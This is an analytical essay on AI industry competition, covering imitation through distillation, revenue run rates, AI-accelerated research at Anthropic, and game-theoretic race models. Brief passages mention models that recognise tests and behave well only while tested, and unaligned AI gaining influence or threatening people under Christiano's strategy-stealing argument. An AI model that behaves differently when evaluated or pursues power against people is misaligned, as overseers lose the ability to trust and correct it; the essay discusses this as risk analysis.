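Followers learn from leaders through published research, the outputs of the leaders' models and the people they hire. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used at least published research to follow OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

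OpenAI released early versions of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many approaches and strengthens those that succeed. It also said that results improved when the model had longer to think. It did not publish the full training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reported a score of 79.8% on a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1.

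DeepSeek trained the model on problems whose answers a program could check, rewarding it for correct answers. Every competitor had learned from OpenAI's announcement that this general approach was worth the expense, much as Soviet physicists had learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning produced by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model would have included AI-written text. Since OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, distillation probably explains less of R1's success than OpenAI suggested.

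Distillation almost certainly works. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from other developers on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, and the smaller models acquired much of R1's skill at mathematics. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, selling access to a model gives rivals material for copying it.

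Staff moves matter more among American companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so OpenAI trained the founders of its strongest rival.

R1 also shows that matching a leader's test scores can overstate an imitator's progress. R1 was 30 times cheaper than o1 by Epoch AI's estimate, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that no one used it for economically valuable work, whereas the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. "No one" is surely an exaggeration, but by this account open-weight models took about a year and a half to go from matching benchmark scores to competing for the most profitable work.

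A leader can narrow these channels. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a commercial reason as well as a safety one in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Keeping a model unreleased is more effective, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot use. Followers may also stop publishing their models' weights. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models, but TecAdmin lists its November flagship, Qwen4-Max, as closed.

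### Users and revenue

Technical and commercial leads no longer coincide. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. ChatGPT has kept by far the larger audience, with more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 by OpenAI's count. For much of the summer of 2026, though, Anthropic appears to have had higher revenue.

The comparison relies on run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue, often a month's, up to a year. Anthropic's run rate was more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to one unnamed source cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (Reuters, 2026). *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) put OpenAI well behind in mid-August, at more than $40 billion. OpenAI may then have regained the lead. In late September, unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI's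 annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion.

These figures are too uncertain for a precise ranking, and no run rate is audited. If both reports about OpenAI are right, its revenue grew by up to three-quarters in under seven weeks, so the earlier figure may have been out of date or the two may have measured different things. The Anthropic figure is somewhat better supported. *AI #190*, a newsletter by thezvi, mentions revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $67 billion a year, although this too comes without a source.

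The two companies also seem to count revenue differently. According to press accounts, Anthropic counts the full price customers pay when Amazon or Google resells its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share when Microsoft resells its models. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap in the summer. To bring Anthropic's $65 billion down to $40 billion, the resellers' share would have to be 38% of everything its customers paid, including those who bought from it directly.

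Anthropic could earn more from a smaller audience because it sold mainly to businesses. The Princeton scholars Narayanan and Kapur note in their essay *Up the Stack* that ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, whereas in early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its money from developers building its models into their own software. OpenAI's early start won it a huge number of consumers, many of whom pay nothing.

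The technical rankings don't explain the change either. When Anthropic apparently moved ahead in revenue, OpenAI had held the top ECI score for most of the previous year. Customers may care about qualities that the index doesn't measure. *AI #197*, published on thezvi, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and its writer kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5, an older model.

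### User data and the cost of leaving

Low switching costs help a careful developer, because it can win back customers who went elsewhere while it was testing. Narayanan and Kapur argue that customers can currently change models very easily. Three companies offer models of similar quality, public benchmarks make this easy to see, and software tools can send the same request to any of them. When products are this alike, economic theory predicts that competition will push the price down to the cost of supplying one more unit. TecAdmin's listed prices fit that prediction. Anthropic cut the price of its flagship by 20% on 9 November, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price.

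Such competition would make it hard for the industry to recover its costs. Narayanan and Kapur cite projections that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. At a 5% profit margin, they would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year to recover that in five years, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current annual output. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to make it harder for customers to switch.

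They can do so by selling products built on the models. A company that uses an AI system for two years accumulates conversations, document indexes, tested instructions and working procedures that may not transfer to a rival. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, could be even harder to replace. Narayanan and Kapur describe agents embedded in every team, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, which would gradually accumulate knowledge that nobody has written down. A customer that cannot move that knowledge to another agent is in effect locked in.

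Contracts that commit a customer to several years of spending would have a similar effect, as would habit. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users attached to the model's personality protested until the company brought it back. Customers may also stay with a familiar supplier because they cannot judge quality. Buyers cannot easily check whether an AI system has given good strategic advice, even afterwards, so they rely on reputation.

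Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge several obstacles to this kind of lock-in. Much of the relevant data is already in other companies' software, such as Salesforce and SAP. Before signing, large customers will demand the right to move their data, and common technical standards could make agents interchangeable. Narayanan and Kapur predict what AI companies will try to do, but they don't measure how often customers leave. They also suggest that the advantage may go to companies established long before ChatGPT. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to win each customer.

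User data could also strengthen a lead, if a popular system learned from its users, improved, and so attracted more of them. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra warn in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the market could tip towards one or a few firms, because large developers can spread the cost of computing power, data and expert staff over more customers and uses. As in Arthur's model, the outcome depends largely on how long systems keep learning from users and how private that learning stays.

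So far the evidence for a decisive data advantage is weak. DeepSeek had a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users when it built R1, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI on the ECI despite ChatGPT's huge audience. Businesses have also been reluctant to let AI developers train on their private data. Narayanan and Kapur think this could change quickly, since a developer would need only one willing customer in each industry to get started. Records of how experts do real work might be far more valuable than casual conversations, so the results to date may not be a reliable guide to the advantage such data could give.

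### AI that speeds up its owner's research

Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one company will pull far ahead by using AI to improve AI. Anthropic's internal figures are the best available evidence on whether that process has begun.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only a third faster.

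Anthropic had also estimated the change in speed directly. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public report in August said AI had produced a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was defensible but gave readers little idea of how close to a doubling the company thought the speed-up was.

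The central result of METR's own 11-week investigation was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. It found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

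Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave a much higher estimate, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the two figures could both be right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

These results are stronger evidence than a company's claims about itself, but outsiders cannot fully check them because Anthropic redacted much of the underlying evidence. They also concern well-specified tasks like those in benchmarks, and progress on such tasks may not carry over to choosing a good research direction. METR reports that people remain in control of the research.

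It is also unclear whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To pass, its progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this test. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment. METR's confidence interval includes speed-ups below and above twofold, so the data fit either view.

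A leader that speeds up widens its lead only if its rivals do not speed up as well. Suppose Linden is six months behind Harrow when Harrow doubles its research pace. If Linden's pace stays the same, Harrow makes two years' worth of progress at the old rate in the next year while Linden makes one, and the gap triples to eighteen months' worth. If both double their pace, the gap remains six months' worth, which Linden can now cover in three months.

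Nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of OpenAI or Google, so we cannot tell from METR's result which of these cases applies. The companies have so far adopted new methods at almost the same time, which suggests that they will at least partly share any speed-up. Anthropic's record ECI score in November is consistent with either the company pulling away or another ordinary change of leader.

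Public rankings could miss a growing lead. METR found that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, including three that had finished training between July and October 2026. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only when these internal models are included. If each company keeps its best system for its own researchers, customers could see three almost equal products while one company moves ahead in private.

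### The same few companies in a different order

The rapid turnover is good evidence that no company has yet turned a technical lead into lasting dominance. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company outside the leading group could join that group. If three developers take turns releasing the best model, with a new release every five weeks, no model or company leads for more than five weeks at a time, yet a fourth developer may never lead.

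Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lead is partly due to hardware, because a company cannot copy a data centre the way it can copy a training method within months. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

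Other developers can sometimes join the group. Anthropic entered after OpenAI and Google, and in April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 on the ECI, when the leader scored 157.9. But few organisations can follow either company's route, because Anthropic began with experienced OpenAI researchers and raised billions of dollars, and Meta was already one of the world's richest companies.

Imitation can also extend a pioneer's influence after it loses its lead. Within months of o1's release, other developers were training their own models to reason in a similar way, so OpenAI's early choice shaped its competitors' products too. If such a method has a hidden flaw, the flaw will remain even when another company takes the lead. A careful developer can also spread its methods through imitation, even if it isn't first. Its rivals are likely to copy a safety technique if it takes little time or money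 or makes their products more useful, but they have much less reason to copy six months of testing.

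## Models of races between fast and careful developers

How much developers test depends partly on what they would gain by releasing first. Game theory can show how large that gain must be before two competing developers both drop their tests, and when a careful developer can keep up without dropping its own.

### A race that leaves both companies worse off

The figures in this first example are invented, not taken from a published model. Two companies, Harrow and Linden, can each release a new AI system now or test it first. Releasing early costs a company 0.5 on average, because the early income doesn't cover the expected cost of accidents. The later market is worth 9 in total. If both companies release early or both test first, each gets 4.5 of that. If only one releases early, it gets 7.2 and the other gets 1.8.

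| | Linden tests first | Linden releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow tests first | 4.5 each | Harrow 1.8, Linden 6.7 |
| Harrow releases early | Harrow 6.7, Linden 1.8 | 4.0 each |

Harrow does better by releasing early whether or not Linden tests. It gets 6.7 instead of 4.5 if Linden tests, and 4.0 instead of 1.8 if Linden doesn't. Linden faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both release early and get 4.0, though each would have got 4.5 if both had tested.

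If early entry wins no extra share, the dilemma disappears. A lone early entrant then gets 4.0 and the latecomer gets 4.5, so both companies wait. With these figures, racing becomes worthwhile once a lone early entrant can expect more than five-ninths (about 56%) of the later market. The first-mover's share can therefore be much smaller than the 80% assumed here and still cause a race.

Linden raises its payoff from 1.8 to 4.0 by matching Harrow's pace. But Harrow releases early either way, so Linden's haste puts a second untested system into use without preventing the first. The example gives Linden a good commercial reason to race, but to justify racing on safety grounds, Linden would also have to show that it will later use its larger market share to make the outcome better than Harrow would have.

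### Testing, shared flaws and waiting for a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a similar choice in which firms can also learn whether their systems are safe. Two identical firms compete over two periods, and each firm's system has the same chance of being unsafe. A firm with a safe system earns a profit of 1 in any period when it has the market to itself. An unsafe system causes an accident, and the firm pays for part of the damage.

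A firm that releases its system in the first period learns for certain whether it is safe, and can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run a test, which never flags a safe system as unsafe but misses some unsafe ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 systems are unsafe and the test catches three-quarters of those. The 40 safe systems and 15 unsafe ones pass, so a system that passes still has a 27% chance of being unsafe.

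Choi and colleagues add two features of the AI industry to their race model. First, developers build many AI products on a few similar AI models, so if one firm's system is unsafe, its rival's is more likely to be unsafe too. Second, if a firm releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when a rival enters later.

Premature release is easiest to see when the test is perfect. An early release then reveals nothing that the test would not, and Choi and colleagues assume that an untested release loses money on average in its first period. So if the two firms could agree on a release date, both would wait for the test.

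Without an agreement, the firms may not wait. Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, an accident costs the firm 1, and both periods matter equally. Releasing early while the other firm waits then costs a firm 0.1 on average. But if the early firm keeps 80% of the market, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, its extra share is worth 0.135 on average. Both firms therefore release early and expect 0.175 each, rather than the 0.225 each would expect if both waited.

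If the flaws are independent, the extra share is worth only 0.06. Harrow gains from going first only if Linden also has a safe system to sell, which is now less likely. Neither firm would go first alone, but each would join a rival that did, because firms that release together split the early loss and each loses only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. The outcome is stable if both firms test or if neither does, so a rumour that Harrow is about to release could start the race.

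Similar AI systems are already a worry because they may all fail at once. In this model, similarity also gives developers more reason to hurry.

The opposite distortion appears when the test is poor and the systems share their flaws, because each firm can then learn from the other's release whether its own system is safe. Suppose 60% of systems are unsafe, the test catches three-quarters of them, and an early entrant keeps 60% of the market. Each firm expects to earn about 0.07 if both wait but only 0.04 if it goes first alone, so neither goes first. If one did, the other would expect 0.16 from watching and then following, and their combined expected earnings would be 0.20 instead of 0.14.

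Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, though it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' combined profits. They also show that if an accident does enough damage to society, and the second period doesn't matter much more than the first, the public is best off when both firms wait. Each firm's reluctance to run the experiment for its rival then protects the public.

Whether firms race or wait too long depends mainly on the level of risk. The numerical analysis assumes that an accident costs a firm as much as one period's profit. Under that assumption, moderately risky systems can produce a race, riskier ones produce too much waiting, and nobody releases the riskiest early under any arrangement. Giving the early entrant a larger share can turn waiting into racing. Better tests do not reliably end the race, because they give the firms as a group more reason to wait but still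 leave each firm a reason to go first.

Their proposed remedies address both the excessive risk a firm takes when it pays for only part of an accident's damage and the excessive caution it shows when it captures only part of a product's benefit. Choi and colleagues show that these two errors cancel when the firm's share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. For example, if consumers gain twice as much from a safe system as the firm does, the firm should pay for a third of the damage from an unsafe one.

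Liability of this kind aligns the firms' combined interest with the public's, but each firm still gains by beating the other to market. To reduce that gain, Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, and access to computing power and data for academic researchers, who might develop less similar systems. Where this isn't enough, they think direct regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, is justified.

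These results depend on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do that, so open release could weaken the first-mover advantage but make mistakes permanent. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damage far exceeds the company's assets. The two firms are identical and cannot spend money on making their systems safer, so the model doesn't show what happens when one developer cares more about safety than the other.

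### Choosing the moment of release

Real developers can choose any release date, not just early or late. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models this choice. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete. In the model, two companies improve their systems, quickly at first and then more slowly, and better systems do less harm. Whoever releases first keeps a fixed share of the market, 70% in the main numerical example.

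Each company wants to release just before the other, which pushes the first release earlier and earlier. This stops when being first with a poor system is worth no more than being second with a good one. In Qi's example, that happens at time 0.38, when the system has reached 32% of its maximum quality according to Qi's formula. A company without rivals would release at 2.40, when quality is at 91%, and the best release time for society is 2.64, when it is at 93%.

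Qi concludes that both companies release at 0.38, but the model implies that one should lead and the other should follow much later with a far better system. Leading and following are equally profitable at 0.38, but a company that releases at the same time as its rival gets half the market instead of 70%, so it earns about 29% less than it would by waiting until 2.40. Qi does find this leader-follower pattern when one company develops faster than the other.

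With this correction, the model is more encouraging for Linden. By going second, Linden earns as much as Harrow from less than half as many customers, because Harrow had to release such a poor system to be first. But Harrow's system still harms the public, and Harrow still serves 70% of the market. Qi fixes that share in advance, so Harrow's customers stay even when Linden offers a system nearly three times as good. If some of them left, Harrow would have less reason to hurry.

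Qi also compares remedies and finds that a minimum quality standard works best, because a company cannot release before its system meets it. Voluntary commitments do almost as well if each company can see when the other breaks its promise and can punish it, but otherwise companies ignore them. A tax equal to the harm moves the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because the reward for being first remains. Choi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about liability.

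Qi claims that compulsory waiting periods make systems worse. Suppose a company must announce that its system is finished, stop improving it, and then wait before release. Qi argues that companies would announce earlier by the length of the wait, so customers would get a worse system on the same date.

This seems mistaken. The wait postpones the leader's and the follower's income equally, so it does not change which position is more attractive. Under Qi's equations, the leader would still finish its system at 0.38, and the same system would reach customers later. The wait improves safety only if somebody uses it to look for flaws or the company may keep working on the system. Qi accepts that continued work would make a delay beneficial.

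The first release comes earlier when there are more competitors. Adding a third company to Qi's example moves the release from 0.38 to about 0.17, because two followers then split the remaining 30%, which makes following less valuable. Qi presents this as a conflict between competition policy and safety. The conflict is weaker if new competitors also take customers from the leader, but Qi assumes they do not.

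### When the first team takes everything

In these models the slower company still has customers, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a winner-take-all race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

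For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5 scores 0.7. It beats a more capable and more careful team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50% instead of 10%.

How much safety a team gives up depends partly on how bad it thinks a rival's success would be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

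Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Let *n* be the number of teams, *e* their enmity, *µ* the highest possible capability, and *s* the safety level they all choose. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *x/µ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than letting a rival win.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by *x*. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*.

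The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

*es/µ = 1/n*, which gives *s = µ/en*

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses full safety. Safety therefore falls when there are more teams or when they are more hostile. It rises with *µ*, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when capability varies widely.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both were fully safe, so neither gains anything from the risk.

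Knowledge makes matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* set at 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
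| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams cut safety to compensate, so the danger is greatest when every team happens to be weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader could lose its lead by being careful. The danger in the model is always lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor anyone else's. Public rankings of AI systems could therefore increase the danger, though Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

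Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled on safety. With a *µ* of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI determines the long-run course, so their results are not evidence that it would. They do show that the risk from a race depends heavily on how much the losing teams stand to lose. "Enmity" in their model need not mean hatred, since a team may fear a rival's success simply because the rival would keep everything. Merging projects, sharing the benefits or guaranteeing the losers a say in how the winner uses its AI would have the same effect as lowering enmity.

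### How a careful developer could keep up

A careful developer competes most easily when its safety tax is small. Armstrong and colleagues find that when no team knows anyone's capability, every team chooses full safety if *µ* is at least *en*. Here *µ* is the range of capabilities divided by the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution, *e* is the enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the range must be at least twice that advantage. Research that lets teams take precautions with less delay reduces the advantage, which makes the condition easier to meet.

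A small safety tax can also change what the fast developer does. If Linden's tests took two weeks instead of six months, Harrow would presumably win fewer extra customers by skipping its own. In the invented example, Harrow would also test once its expected share as the only early entrant fell below 56%. But nobody knows how large the safety tax will be for much more capable systems. Testing them could take longer, particularly if they can recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

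A developer that is already ahead can use its lead to be safer. In the Armstrong model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. A follower could overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a prize worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60% chance of getting something worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of about 0.3, so the follower has no reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 0.3.

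Some people conclude that a careful developer should race now so that it can slow down later. This requires a lead that lasts longer than the tests, and no recent model has led Epoch AI's index for as long as Linden's six months. It also requires the leader to slow down after its investors, staff and customers have grown used to winning. Its efforts to build the lead give its rivals a reason to hurry too.

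Third, careful developers may be able to copy whatever works for reckless ones. In 2019 Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument from game theory. In certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

Christiano applied the idea to people competing for long-run influence with unaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals conflict with theirs. He suggested that for any strategy such an AI might use, a similarly sized group of people could use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can decide later how to use it. If people begin with 99% of the world's resources and copy the best strategies, they should expect to end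 up with about 99%.

If the same reasoning holds for companies, Linden doesn't have to be first, as long as it has comparable resources and can copy Harrow's successes. But if Harrow's success comes from skipping tests, Linden cannot copy it and remain careful. Strategy-stealing therefore depends on a small safety tax. Christiano similarly recognised that unless people learn to build AI that reliably pursues their goals, unaligned systems will be able to think of plans that people cannot match.

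He also listed ten other ways in which the assumption could fail. In one, an AI that doesn't care whether people survive threatens to kill them, and people have no equivalent threat. In another, people care mostly about the near future and spend resources that a more patient AI would save and invest. He later added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought at the time that it was a good idea.

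Timing also makes the assumption harder to apply to companies. If Linden copies Harrow's strategy six months late, it will get similar results only if the same opportunities are still there. If Harrow has already bought the available chips, or is improving its systems faster every month, the same moves will bring Linden less.

### People playing the race

These models assume that players calculate perfectly and without emotion. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes how real people behaved in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among possible advances and chooses up to two other actions, without knowing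 the other teams' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens. Teams that build the most advanced kind of AI usually roll dice at the end to find out whether it is safe.

When research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They stressed safety when talking to governments, but often gave it lower priority in private. Players frequently stole one another's research and broke agreements in secret. Hurried deals near the end usually failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between rivals, preferably through agreements that built trust early and let each side check on the other.

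More than one team often completed the most advanced AI on the final turn, so being fastest did not bring sole control. But this made the ending more dangerous, because each of those teams rolled separately for safety and a single failure made the outcome bad for everyone. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, two would both be safe only 64% of the time.

Races often divided the teams of players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the bloc that was behind used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. None of the mathematical models allows for this. If real governments behaved the same way, a commanding lead could be dangerous for the leader too, and being first would be less valuable.

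The players were far from a random sample. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI risk. Existing groups, including AI companies, think tanks, insurers and university courses, arranged the others, usually after hearing about the game by word of mouth. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge probably made the play better informed, but these players may also have arrived expecting a race.

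The game encourages racing. Its designers gave the teams victory conditions and wrote the rules so that companies outpace governments unless the governments act early. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and who filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The facilitators could also introduce scientific breakthroughs, which may partly explain why several teams so often finished together. Since nobody ran a version with weaker rewards for winning, the sessions can't show how much of the racing came from the players and how much from the rules.

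## How AI developers have acted under competition

Unlike players in a role-playing game, AI companies can lose customers, staff and investors by waiting. Their conduct is therefore another kind of evidence on whether being careful makes a developer lose its position. This evidence is observational, because the companies choose when to be careful and we can't see what would have happened in the same year if they had moved faster.

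### Caution before ChatGPT

Google invented much of the technology behind chatbots but was late to deploy it. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. In May 2021 the company demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA but did not put it on general release. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to start their own chatbot company. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's managers told staff that false answers from a chatbot would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

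Google then hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bard opened to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT, but Google needed much longer to catch up technically. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red".

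Google probably lost the largest chatbot audience because of its delay. In October 2025 it reported 650 million monthly users for Gemini, while OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. The gap in monthly users is larger than 150 million, because a weekly count leaves out people who visit less often. Google remained among the leading developers despite the delay, but few careful developers own a search engine, a phone operating system and their own line of AI chips. It is unclear how much of Google's hesitation was care for the public, since a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce clicks on the search advertisements that earn most of Google's money.

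Anthropic's early history is closer to Linden's situation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. Amodei thinks the decision had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic arguably could have had ChatGPT's success.

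Anthropic was a small company without a product when it waited six months in 2022, and four years later it apparently earned more than OpenAI for part of a summer. A developer can therefore survive a six-month delay, even without Google's resources. However, Anthropic is well known because it recovered, and a careful start-up that waited as long and then ran out of money would have received less attention. Anthropic also raised billions of dollars after the delay and released models about as often as its rivals, so its recovery doesn't show that a developer can be slower than its rivals every time.

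### Policies that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have safety policies that take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. But if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements.

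OpenAI attached four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Allowing such adjustments makes some sense, because withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people if anyone can already buy it elsewhere.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, and the fourth condition is weak on its own. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, though four times as many attempts would succeed as before. Only the third condition guards against this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

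According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional pledge. The stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would "set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

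Anthropic replaced the old pledge with three commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The first two cover "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
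- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the most dangerous kind when teams know each other's capabilities, and the industry is usually in a close race. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still had an appendix of commitments tied to competitors.

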